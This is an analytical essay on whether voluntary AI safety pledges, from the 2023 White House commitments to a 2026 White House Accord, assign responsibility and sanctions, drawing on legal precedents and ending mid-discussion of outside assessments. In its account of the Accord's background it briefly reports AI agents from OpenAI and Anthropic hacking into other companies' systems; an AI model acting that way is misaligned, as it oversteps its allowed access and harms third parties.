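# Whether non-binding industry commitments can assign responsibility and sanctions for breaches

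## What have AI developers promised, and what do the promises leave out?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have signed several joint statements promising to test their models, the trained programs behind chatbots and AI agents, for dangerous abilities and to let outsiders check their work. One statement also includes a promise to hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. Governments arranged the signings, but no court can enforce the statements themselves. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence" as the official name for AI, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

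Most of the signatories are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They are few, they compete hard, and they know far more about their own systems than any regulator does. Voluntary promises therefore appeal to governments, which can get them quickly and without writing technical rules. Such promises are also hard to police. If a company breaks one, someone has to notice, say so with some authority and impose some consequence. Courts do this for laws and contracts. A voluntary statement has to include its own procedure for doing so, or the job falls to outsiders, who may not take it up.

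### Binding texts and ratifying bodies

A non-binding commitment is a public promise made without the intention of creating legal duties between the parties. A binding text is made with that intention and also meets the formal conditions that the law sets for a contract, a treaty or a statute. If OpenAI breaks a non-binding promise that it made alongside Google, Google cannot sue over the promise. Customers, investors or a regulator may still challenge a public statement that turned out to be false, but they would have to rely on other law.

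People who think a non-binding pledge lacks force sometimes object that nobody ratified it. They can mean that no body approved the text, or that there is no body to approve a finding that a member breached it. Either kind of approval would give the text or the finding an authority over the members that it otherwise lacks. Approval of a text is more familiar from treaties. An American president can sign a treaty, but the country can ratify it only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. For a pledge by companies, the nearest equivalent would be an act of Congress that turned the pledge into law.

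Approval is less familiar for a finding of breach, which is a decision that a named party did not do what it had promised. When one government accuses another of breaking the rules of the World Trade Organization, a small panel of experts hears the case and writes a report. The report has legal force between the two governments only once the Dispute Settlement Body, where all the member governments sit, adopts it. Companies could set up a similar process for a voluntary code without first making the code legally binding. A committee would investigate, and the members would vote on whether to adopt its conclusion as the view of the group.

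### The parts of an enforceable rule

Suppose one wants a breach to lead, fairly predictably, to a cost for whoever committed it. Five things then have to be in place:

1. a duty precise enough that people can tell when a company has broken it;
2. a named party responsible for that duty;
3. someone who finds the breach;
4. a sanction, which can be any cost that someone imposes because of the breach, from public criticism or expulsion to a fine;
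5. someone who applies the sanction.

A speed limit sets a duty, which is the number on the sign, and makes the driver responsible for meeting it. A camera detects breaches, and the traffic authority collects the fines. If the sign said "a responsible speed" instead of a number, the camera could not detect a breach, even if the rest of the system stayed the same.

A commitment's legal force does not determine whether it assigns responsibility and sanctions for breaches. Many treaties bind the states that signed them but appoint nobody to find or punish breaches. A trade association can expel a member for ignoring a code of conduct that no court would enforce. Voluntary commitments therefore have to be judged by what their texts provide.

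American law already holds some corporate promises to a similar standard. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, negotiates agreements with companies to reduce those threats. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former CFIUS negotiator explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The five parts set much the same requirements. They separate who enforces a duty from the consequences of breaching it because a voluntary text can easily state a clear duty without providing anyone to enforce it.

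### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the administration of President Joe Biden, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The commitments vary a good deal in precision. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public release within the scope of the text, including the safety evaluations performed and the model's main limitations. Anyone can check whether such a report exists. They also promised internal and external red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find out how it fails, before major releases. This would be harder for an outsider to check, but a company would know whether it had done it. Other commitments, such as to "prioritize" research on societal risks and to support AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer, are so loosely worded that almost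 any company could claim to have kept them.

The scope clause has a serious ambiguity that no one was assigned to resolve. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every later flagship model is covered. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a company slightly behind the leader can release models for years without owing a report on any of them.

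The 2023 commitments also gave nobody the job of deciding whether a company had kept its word, and they attached no sanction. The drafters called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Lawmakers were meant to supply the missing parts. More companies made commitments in September 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but the expected federal law did not follow. Three years later Congress was still at an impasse and Trump still opposed legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The 2023 commitments may therefore still be in effect by their own terms, unless the laws that several states have since passed count as such regulations.

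The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the British and South Korean governments obtained them from 16 companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to define the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risk enough. Before the next summit in France, each also promised to publish a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

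This is a real advance on 2023. The duty to publish a framework before a known event is one that a company either meets or does not. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is also the strongest undertaking in any of the three texts. Its weakness is that it is self-judging, because each company chooses its own threshold and then decides whether it has stayed below it. A company that sets the threshold high enough would never have to hold back a model. The signatories also need not publish information if doing so would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which the company judges for itself. Governments and other "trusted actors" can expect more detail, so they might be well placed to spot a breach, but nobody asked them to rule on one.

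Six months before the Seoul summit, at a summit at Bletchley Park, four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, given this report, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The government did not use the occasion to accuse any company of a breach, even though it had received the earlier promise and had a direct interest in it. Outside researchers have since scored companies on how well they kept their commitments, though the signatories never gave them that role. Yoshua Bengio, who was then leading an international scientific report on AI risks, welcomed the Seoul text and said that it would need regulatory measures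 alongside it.

### The Accord of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the danger was less hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and several executives had called for slower development. Trump invited the industry to lunch at the White House on 29 September and secured a one-page agreement there.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the signatories, appears to have written much of the pact. He began thinking about it at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text. Zuckerberg himself credited the company leaders as a group. Either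 way, the people who would have to keep the promise chose its wording, which helps explain some of what follows.

Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended the lunch but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier, but the Accord requires nothing of them.

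The text centres on four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length from the version on Trump's Truth Social account. The first layer is internal controls. A company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats in particular, and adds that models must not hack into other systems. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from the team and the auditor and must make sure the company acts on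 them.

Banks and listed companies have long used this arrangement. The National Law Review describes its principle as not letting management be the only judge of its own controls. The Accord improves in this respect on the 2023 text, which listed good practices but created no structure inside the company to make sure anyone followed them.

The signatories write that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the board committee holds that responsibility within each company. Under this wording, each company is responsible only for its own models. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies were "really going to be policing each other", but the only joint work the signatories agreed to was meeting regularly and developing standards and best practices.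 The words "every company" also cover more companies than the six that signed. Crowell & Moring point out that the text purports to speak for all those who train and deploy frontier models, and that those who deploy them are a much larger group than the signatories.

The signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The former CFIUS negotiator writes that any government lawyer would strike both words from an agreement, because nobody can show that a statement using them is false. A company can say it believes it should hire an auditor, and then not hire one, without contradicting itself. The companies use the firmer "will" only near the end, where they say that they will meet.

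This criticism is mostly right but goes a little too far. In the last sentence of the text, the signatories call the controls and audits critical, whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" can only mean the four layers. The wording is looser than a lawyer would have made it, but it is a promise, and a signatory that never hired an auditor could not fairly say that it had only expressed an opinion.

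How much a company has promised depends on the layer of oversight. A company either has an external auditor, an internal team and a board committee or it does not, but it is unclear what would make its internal controls "robust", because the Accord neither defines the word nor names anyone to define it. The National Law Review lists further gaps. The Accord sends the auditor's reports to the board committee but has no rules on the auditor's qualifications or independence, the testing methods or the contents of the reports. It also does not require companies to publish the audits or specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

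The most important omission is that none of the four layers makes a release depend on the result of a test. In Seoul the companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, but under the Accord they promise to monitor, check and remedy. A signatory could release a model the day after a damning audit, tell its board that remedies were under way, and reasonably argue that it had kept to the text. That leaves very little basis for holding a signatory responsible for an unsafe release, meaning one made without the tests or safeguards that a commitment requires.

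Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Someone who breaks a morally binding promise has done wrong, and others may think less of him for it, though no court will hear the case. In terms of the five parts, the sanction is public disapproval, and anyone can apply it. But disapproval requires a fairly clear view that a particular company failed to do a particular thing, and the Accord gives nobody the job of establishing that. Trump also said that if something goes wrong "their companies are at stake", which is true of a disaster but much less true of a skipped audit that nobody hears about.

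Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, described the Accord more modestly as a voluntary statement of principles that "sets forth expectations". No official announced a way to enforce it. When asked about misused models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that can act against companies for deceptive statements.

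### The dates of December 2026

At the signing, Trump spoke of a board to oversee the field and a committee with perhaps ten members, but named nobody. On 4 October he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force drawn from across the government that is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. One of his three deputies is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, so that agency is represented even though Trump did not mention it. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group adopted its charter in mid-October.

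On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which the White House published on X that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and as of 6 December 2026 none of the deadlines had arrived.

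Deadlines make it much easier to tell when a company has broken a promise. In September a company without an auditor could say that it was still looking, but if it still has none on 1 January 2027, it will have missed a deadline it agreed to in public. The promises also vary in strength. In the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "committed to" having minimum standards by the end of January, but said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then. A company whose committee does not meet until March will therefore not have broken its promise.

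The auditor's task has also changed. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. In the December statement, the companies are to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds like a broader and more continuous job, though it may just be a press office's summary. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors' work. The order of events is also odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards for the controls being audited. A board committee that meets on the last permitted day will be reviewing compliance with standards that may have been settled only hours earlier.

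Another weakness is that companies must announce only one of the five milestones, the roadmap. A company could hire an auditor, or fail to, without saying so publicly. Journalists will presumably ask, and a company with good news will want to share it, so silence in January would suggest, but not prove, that a company had missed a milestone.

Under the December statement, a board committee is to review the company's "compliance with the Accord". This is the first time any of the three texts has given someone the task of deciding whether a signatory kept its promise, and the task goes to the signatory's own board. Independent directors can be tougher than executives expect, and they have duties to shareholders who would suffer from a disaster. But the company is still judging itself, and the committee does not have to publish its conclusions. The task force could have been asked to confirm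 the committees' conclusions, including any findings of breach, but the December milestones do not give it that role. They also attach no consequence to a missed date.

### Toothless or useful?

Several lawyers criticized the Accord. Kimberlee Weatherall, of the University of Sydney, told the BBC that she found it "deeply unimpressive", MercoPress reports, because companies can decide for themselves what safety means. At the University of Melbourne, Jeannie Paterson thought self-regulation might produce only minimal safeguards. The former CFIUS negotiator finds nothing in the Accord that legally compels anyone to behave differently, and considers it even more important that the companies' commercial reasons for pushing ahead are unchanged. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, wants legal liability and regulation instead, because developers now make unsafe decisions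 as they race each other, and the public bears the consequences.

The negotiator also finds the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. That is fair, and on one point the companies have retreated. In 2023 they promised to publish reports on their significant new models, but the Accord does not require them to publish anything.

In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors, because without them those who do the work properly lose business to those who do not. A company chooses and pays its own auditor, and a thorough audit costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing. Since a careless firm's certificate looks much the same to an outsider, companies tend to choose the cheaper audit. The Accord's credibility depends most on the external audit, so this objection is more damaging than the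 general one that the text is voluntary.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes the best case for the Accord. It values a pledge that the industry can adapt as models change, and it prefers auditors chosen by the companies to auditors licensed by the government, because licensing has its own problems. Controls and audits can also reveal a flaw before it hurts anyone. If something does go wrong, the records would help courts and the public tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato argues that because the promise is public, a federal agency such as the FTC could punish a company that breaks it, giving self-regulation a means of outside enforcement.

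Cato defends the text and critics attack it, but both sides accept that it contains no sanction. Cato expects a regulator to supply one. Some critics doubt that any regulator will, and others think so important a matter should not depend on it. Cato calls the industry's responsibilities "explicit and clear", but also asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are robust. It is unsure whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, or what would happen to a new developer that had never signed.

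Cato also worries that the punishment for breaking the Accord could be too harsh, because the text neither specifies nor limits what the government may do in response. An administration could respond with a lawsuit, or with export controls that amount to a ban on a product, and it would need little justification for choosing the harsher option. Cato cites Anthropic's recent troubles with the federal government as a sign that this can happen. If Cato is right, companies have their own reason to want the consequences of a breach in writing.

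The signatories write that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which is more tentative than the "first step" of 2023. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles, including independent evaluation by third parties. Crowell & Moring report that California enacted a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026 and that Illinois already requires safety audits. A legislature that adopted the four layers would be ratifying the text in the first, more familiar sense, but none has yet done so. The three sets of promises currently compare with the five parts of an enforceable rule as follows.

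| Part of an enforceable rule | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The Accord, September 2026, with the December dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precise duty | In places: public reports on significant new models. Other commitments are too vague to break. | In places: a published safety framework by the next summit, and no release of a model whose risks the company cannot reduce enough. | In places: a team and an auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027. "Robust" has no definition, and no release depends on a test. |
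| A named responsible party | Each of the seven companies | Each of the 16 companies | Each of the six companies, for its own technology only |
| Someone who finds the breach | Nobody | Nobody; each company applies its own thresholds | The company's own board committee, with reports from an auditor whom the company hires |
| A sanction | None | None | None in the text; "morally binding", according to Trump |
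| Someone who applies it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

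## How can a text that binds nobody still guide conduct and name who is responsible?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Businesses have long made promises of this kind, because they sometimes want to hold each other to an agreement as a matter of honour without letting a judge enforce it. An English dispute over tissue paper is the standard example of how they give up legal enforcement.

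### A pledge in honour only

In 1913 Rose and Frank, a New York firm, agreed with the English manufacturer J. R. Crompton & Brothers to sell its carbon-copy tissue paper in America. The two firms wrote that this was not a "formal or legal agreement" and that no court in either country would have jurisdiction over it. They pledged in honour only to keep to the arrangement, which they later extended to 1920. In 1919 Crompton ended it without notice and refused to deliver paper that Rose and Frank had already ordered. Rose and Frank sued over both.

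In *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, the House of Lords held in December 1924 that the parties' arrangement was not legally binding. Business people may agree that a deal will have no legal consequences, and these parties had plainly said so. Rose and Frank still won their claim over the orders Crompton had accepted, because each was an ordinary contract of sale regardless of the wider arrangement.

Because of the honour clause, Rose and Frank got no compensation for losing the American business. They also got no ruling on who had behaved badly, since a court that finds no duty need not ask whether anyone broke it. But the clause did not apply to the contracts that the parties made along the way. Similarly, if an AI developer hires an auditor because of the Accord, a court can enforce the contract between them, even though the other signatories cannot sue over the developer's promise to hire one.

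Governments also make many non-binding agreements, and the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that clarifies and develops international law, is now studying them. The Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on 5 June 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). It issued the final version of its annual report, which covers this work, on 14 September (International Law Commission, 2026).

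The draft test is close to the one in *Rose and Frank*. An agreement binds only if the participants meant it to, and an express statement that it does not bind is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained on behalf of the drafting committee that "normally" leaves room for texts that contradict themselves. A declaration might, for example, disclaim legal force but also set up a procedure for legal disputes. A month earlier another member, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, had opposed a similar qualifier, arguing that it would weaken the priority of the parties' express words.

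The Commission has not yet settled what legal effects a non-binding agreement can have. Santalova reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that members discussed several indirect effects, such as helping to interpret a treaty. They were more cautious about good faith and about estoppel, which can stop a party from going back on a position others have relied on. The Commission expects draft conclusions on these effects in 2027, along with a list of signs that the parties meant to be bound. Oyarzábal complained about the slow pace but also feared that too much legal clarity could deprive governments of a tool they increasingly use.

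None of this will apply directly to a pledge by companies, because the draft covers only states and international organizations. Fife said the committee rejected the phrase "other entities" because readers might have taken it to include private ones.

### Is law all or nothing?

The House of Lords and the Commission both ask whether or not the text binds. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), proposed describing agreements along three dimensions instead. Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound. Precision is how clearly the rules define what the parties must do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to outsiders to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. Abbott and Snidal call an arrangement soft law if it is weaker on at least one of the three. Governments often have good reason to choose soft law,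 because it is quicker to negotiate, lets them keep more independence, and allows them to learn before they commit themselves.

Other lawyers think that this blurs a distinction between binding and non-binding norms that should stay clear. Prosper Weil warned in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983) that if norms can be more or less binding, states will no longer know what they have accepted. Jan Klabbers argued in *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996) that ordinary law can already handle the subtleties, since a binding rule can be vague, conditional or mild. A judge also has to decide for one side or the other, and cannot rule that a company is bound only to a degree.

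Weil and Klabbers seem to be right that a text either creates a legal obligation or doesn't. Rose and Frank recovered damages for the orders and nothing for the arrangement, and it is hard to see what a halfway result would have looked like. But the other two dimensions, precision and delegation, can vary whether or not a text is binding. Of the five parts of an enforceable rule, the precise duty falls under precision, while the people who find a breach and apply a sanction fall under delegation.

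### Where the influence comes from

A non-binding text can set a standard that many people then share. In 1988 a committee of bank supervisors from about a dozen rich countries, which meets in Basel, recommended that international banks hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The committee had no power to make law, but more than a hundred countries eventually adopted the standard, usually by writing it into their own rules. Because the standard was a single number, lenders could compare a bank in Tokyo with one in Frankfurt, and a bank that fell below 8 percent looked weak everywhere. If the committee had asked only for "robust" capital, as the Accord asks for "robust" controls, every bank would have claimed to meet the standard.

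A non-binding text can also shift the burden of explanation onto those who depart from it. Under British listing rules, large companies must either follow a code of good governance or explain publicly why they have not. The code advises against letting a chief executive become chairman of the same company. In 2008 the retailer Marks & Spencer made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman anyway. It had to write to its shareholders to justify the decision, and some large investors objected in public. Without the code, the shareholders would have had to show why the appointment was a bad idea. But the duty to explain came from the listing rules, which are binding. A company that has only made a pledge can ignore both the advice and any request for reasons.

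Sometimes a voluntary text names who is responsible for harm and later becomes the basis for binding law. In 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration on outer space. It made states responsible for their own activities in space and those of their private companies, and made a state that launches an object liable for the damage the object causes abroad. The declaration was not binding, but governments put the same principles into a treaty in 1967 and added a detailed convention on liability in 1972. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada billed the Soviet Union for the search and clean-up. The Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had requested.

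Finally, outsiders can judge signatories by a non-binding text. In 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act. Their promises included respect for human rights, but they made clear that the text was not a treaty. The next year the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record how the Soviet government was breaking its promises. They could quote a text that their own leaders had signed and had published in the Soviet press, which made their reports harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda. Western diplomats raised such cases at later meetings. The Final Act did not protect the dissidents, however, and the Soviet authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp.

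### What a recommendation can require

The space declaration had no legal force of its own because the UN Charter mostly limits the Assembly to making recommendations to member states. At the founding conference in 1945, the Philippines proposed letting the Assembly make binding international law, but the other delegations overwhelmingly rejected the idea. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, so the proposal would have let a majority of small states legislate for the large ones. Members instead agreed to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, where five powers have a veto.

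The main exception is the UN's own affairs, especially its budget. The Assembly sets each state's share of the costs, and a state that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. This is a complete rule, with an exact duty, a named debtor and a sanction. States accepted it because it concerned the running of their own organization.

In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice considered whether UN General Assembly resolutions had helped to create a legal ban on using nuclear weapons, as some states argued. The Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal since 1961. The Court answered that resolutions can be evidence of customary law, meaning rules that bind states because they follow them in the belief that the law requires it, depending on what a resolution says and how states came to adopt it. Several of these resolutions had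 passed despite many negative votes and abstentions, and the nuclear powers and their allies continued to rely on deterrence. The Court concluded that the resolutions showed deep concern about nuclear weapons but did not establish a ban. Even a long series of declarations is weak evidence of what the law requires if the states that would have to change their behaviour keep voting against them.

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht*, the British judge Hersch Lauterpacht (1955) had given recommendations more weight. The case concerned South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa governed under a mandate from the League of Nations. The Court had advised in 1950 that the Assembly had inherited the League's task of supervising the territory. In 1954 the Assembly asked whether it could decide on reports and petitions from the territory by a two-thirds majority, and the Court answered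 that it could. Lauterpacht agreed, but asked what effect such decisions had if South Africa was free to ignore them.

He argued that South Africa did not have to accept a recommendation, but did have to consider it in good faith and give its reasons if it decided against it. A state that ignores one recommendation after another may act lawfully each time, he added, but if it persistently puts its own judgment above that of the whole organization, it may at some point abuse its right to refuse and so act illegally. The state's position weakens as the Assembly comes closer to unanimity.

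This is a clever way to derive a duty from a text that imposes none, but it has two difficulties. Lauterpacht thought nobody could tell exactly where impropriety became illegality, so a state could not know in advance which refusal would make its conduct illegal. The argument also depends heavily on the mandate. South Africa had agreed to govern the territory under international supervision, which would be meaningless if it could discard the supervisor's advice unread. A state that had never accepted supervision would owe the Assembly much less. The caution about good faith in the Commission's 2026 debates suggests that lawyers still have not agreed how far the idea extends.

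South Africa kept refusing. The Assembly declared the mandate at an end in 1966, and in 1971 the Court advised that South Africa was occupying the territory illegally. The Court relied on South Africa's breaches of the mandate, which was binding, and on Security Council decisions, so it never had to test Lauterpacht's theory. But it accepted that the Assembly could itself determine that South Africa had broken the mandate, even though most of the Assembly's powers are only to recommend. A body that cannot give orders can therefore still find that a breach has occurred. South Africa did not give up the territory until 1990.

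Companies could get the same result without Lauterpacht's theory by promising that any member that rejects its auditor's advice will publish its reasons.

### Dividing the bill for a polluted site

American pollution law offers the clearest case of officials naming who is responsible, and for how much, without binding anyone. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make those responsible for a contaminated site pay to clean it up. If nobody can separate one company's pollution from another's, a court can hold any one of the companies liable for the entire bill. That company can then seek contributions from the others (Dahlquist, 2001, *Making Sense of Superfund Allocation Decisions*), so a clean-up can lead to a second round of litigation over who owes what.

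In 1986 Congress added a way to avoid some of this. Section 122(e)(3) of the statute, now in the U.S. Code's *§ 9622. Settlements*, lets the government prepare a "nonbinding preliminary allocation of responsibility", which divides the total cost among the companies in percentages. EPA's *Superfund Program; Non-Binding Preliminary Allocations of Responsibility (NBAR)* (1987) gives guidelines for preparing one.

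A hypothetical site will cost $10 million to clean. A paint maker, a plating shop and the company that operated the site all sent waste there. Officials can trace 80,000 gallons to these three, but another 20,000 gallons sit in unlabeled drums.

| Company | Waste traced to it | Share by volume | Final share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint maker | 40,000 gallons | 50% | 40% | $4.0 million |
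| Plating shop | 24,000 gallons | 30% | 24% | $2.4 million |
| Site operator | 16,000 gallons | 20% | 36% | $3.6 million |

EPA first divides responsibility by the volume of waste each company sent, spreading the untraced waste over the known companies in the same proportions. The paint maker sent half of the traced waste, so it begins with half of the responsibility. Officials then adjust the shares. An operator that managed waste badly deserves a larger share, though the guidelines leave the amount to judgment. If officials assign 20 percent of the total to the running of the site and divide the other 80 percent by volume, the paint maker's share falls to 40 percent and the plating shop's to 24 percent. The operator owes 16 percent for its waste and 20 percent for running the site badly.

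If the plating shop had gone bankrupt, EPA would have divided its 24 percent between the paint maker and the operator in proportion to their existing shares, raising those shares to about 53 and 47 percent. The shares always add up to 100 percent because the agency wants to recover the whole cost. They therefore only partly reflect who did what, and a company may have to pay for drums that someone else left. The factors that Congress listed also include the strength of the evidence, the ability to pay and the risks of going to trial. Congress listed toxicity too, but EPA did not base its standard method on it because the calculations were complex and scientists disagreed about how toxic some substances were.

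Congress barred courts from reviewing an allocation or admitting it as evidence in any proceeding. It added that an allocation is not a statement about who caused the harm or whether the harm can be divided. The reasons are probably practical. If the plating shop could show a judge the 24 percent figure, it would argue that it could never owe more. If the other companies could use the figure against it, the shop would fight the estimate as hard as a verdict. And if a court could review the figure, the companies might spend longer litigating it than negotiating the settlement. Because nobody can use the figure in court, officials can work it out from imperfect records, and the companies remain free to trade percentages among themselves.

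The number still matters because EPA uses it to judge settlement offers. Once the agency sends formal notice, the companies have 60 days to make an offer. To count as substantial, an offer must at least equal the combined shares of the companies making it and cover a predominant part of the clean-up, on terms the agency can accept. The paint maker and the operator could together offer $7.6 million and probably qualify. The plating shop could not qualify by offering only its full share of $2.4 million, so it has a reason to join the others. If EPA turns down a substantial offer, it must explain why in writing. The government can still pursue a company that stays out of the settlement.

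In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the allocation has no obligation but a great deal of precision and delegation, because the companies' shares come from an agency that can compel witnesses to testify and hand over documents. But it would not work without the binding law behind it. The plating shop takes the 24 percent figure seriously because a court might otherwise make it pay for everything. An industry body that blamed an AI developer for 24 percent of an accident could not subpoena the records, and it would have no such threat to back its figure unless some other law supplied one.

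By the mid-1990s, EPA had hardly ever made an allocation. It had warned in 1987 that allocations would not be routine, since it preferred polluters to work out their shares among themselves. Preparing one also takes a lot of staff time, and officials have to tell several angry companies, and sometimes another federal agency, how much each should pay. The guidelines remain listed on EPA's website, under *Guidance*.

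## Who decides whether a company has broken its promise?

If people suspect that an AI developer has broken a voluntary promise, the decision could fall to the company itself, its board, the other signatories, an auditor or evaluator whom the company lets in, outside researchers and campaigners, or a government. Nobody can use such a promise to make the company hand over its records, as the EPA can make companies do when it works out who should pay for a polluted site.

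Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Anyone who holds others to account must be able to see what they did, make them justify it and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, as strong on this test. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, its advisory committees debate that evidence, and it can take a device off the market. This is one analyst's rating, but it is hard to dispute. Under the voluntary AI promises, only a company's own board comes close to having all three powers.

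| Who might decide | What they can see | Who pays them | Must anyone act on their finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Nearly everything, if staff look | The company | Only if its executives choose to |
| Its board | What executives and auditors pass on | The company | Executives must, but the public may never hear of it |
| Other signatories | Rivals' released models and published documents | Themselves | No |
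| An auditor or invited evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company, or donors | No |
| Outside researchers and campaigners | Released models and published documents | Universities or donors | No |
| A government | What companies share, and what the law lets it demand | Taxpayers | Only where a law requires it |

### The company and its board

A company's staff know the most about whether it kept a promise to test a model, because they ran the tests or know that nobody did. Sometimes they disclose failures even though it is against their own interest. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in several small ways over the previous year. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of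 a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses had created little risk. Such admissions are useful, but a company will probably admit to a three-day delay more readily than to a dangerous release.

The board can overrule or dismiss the executives. OpenAI's board has a safety committee with the power to delay a release. But directors depend on executives for most of what they know. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2022, later said that its members learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Directors may also find their power hard to use. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been candid with it, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

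The company pays its directors, often partly in shares, so a finding that stops a lucrative release may cost them money too. The board committees under the Accord will have the same problem.

### Rivals

The other signatories have the expertise to judge a frontier model, and once a rival has released one they can test it like any other customer. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also arranged to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results. Such testing can show that a model behaves badly, but not whether the developer ran the pre-release tests it had promised, because the evidence for that is on the developer's own computers.

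Customers and officials would also have good reason to distrust a company that accused its main competitor. None of the three joint texts calls for the signatories to judge one another.

### Scores from public documents

Outside researchers have no commercial reason to favour one company over another, but they have to work mainly from what companies publish. The most thorough outside assessment so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by July 2024, when Apple became the last to join.

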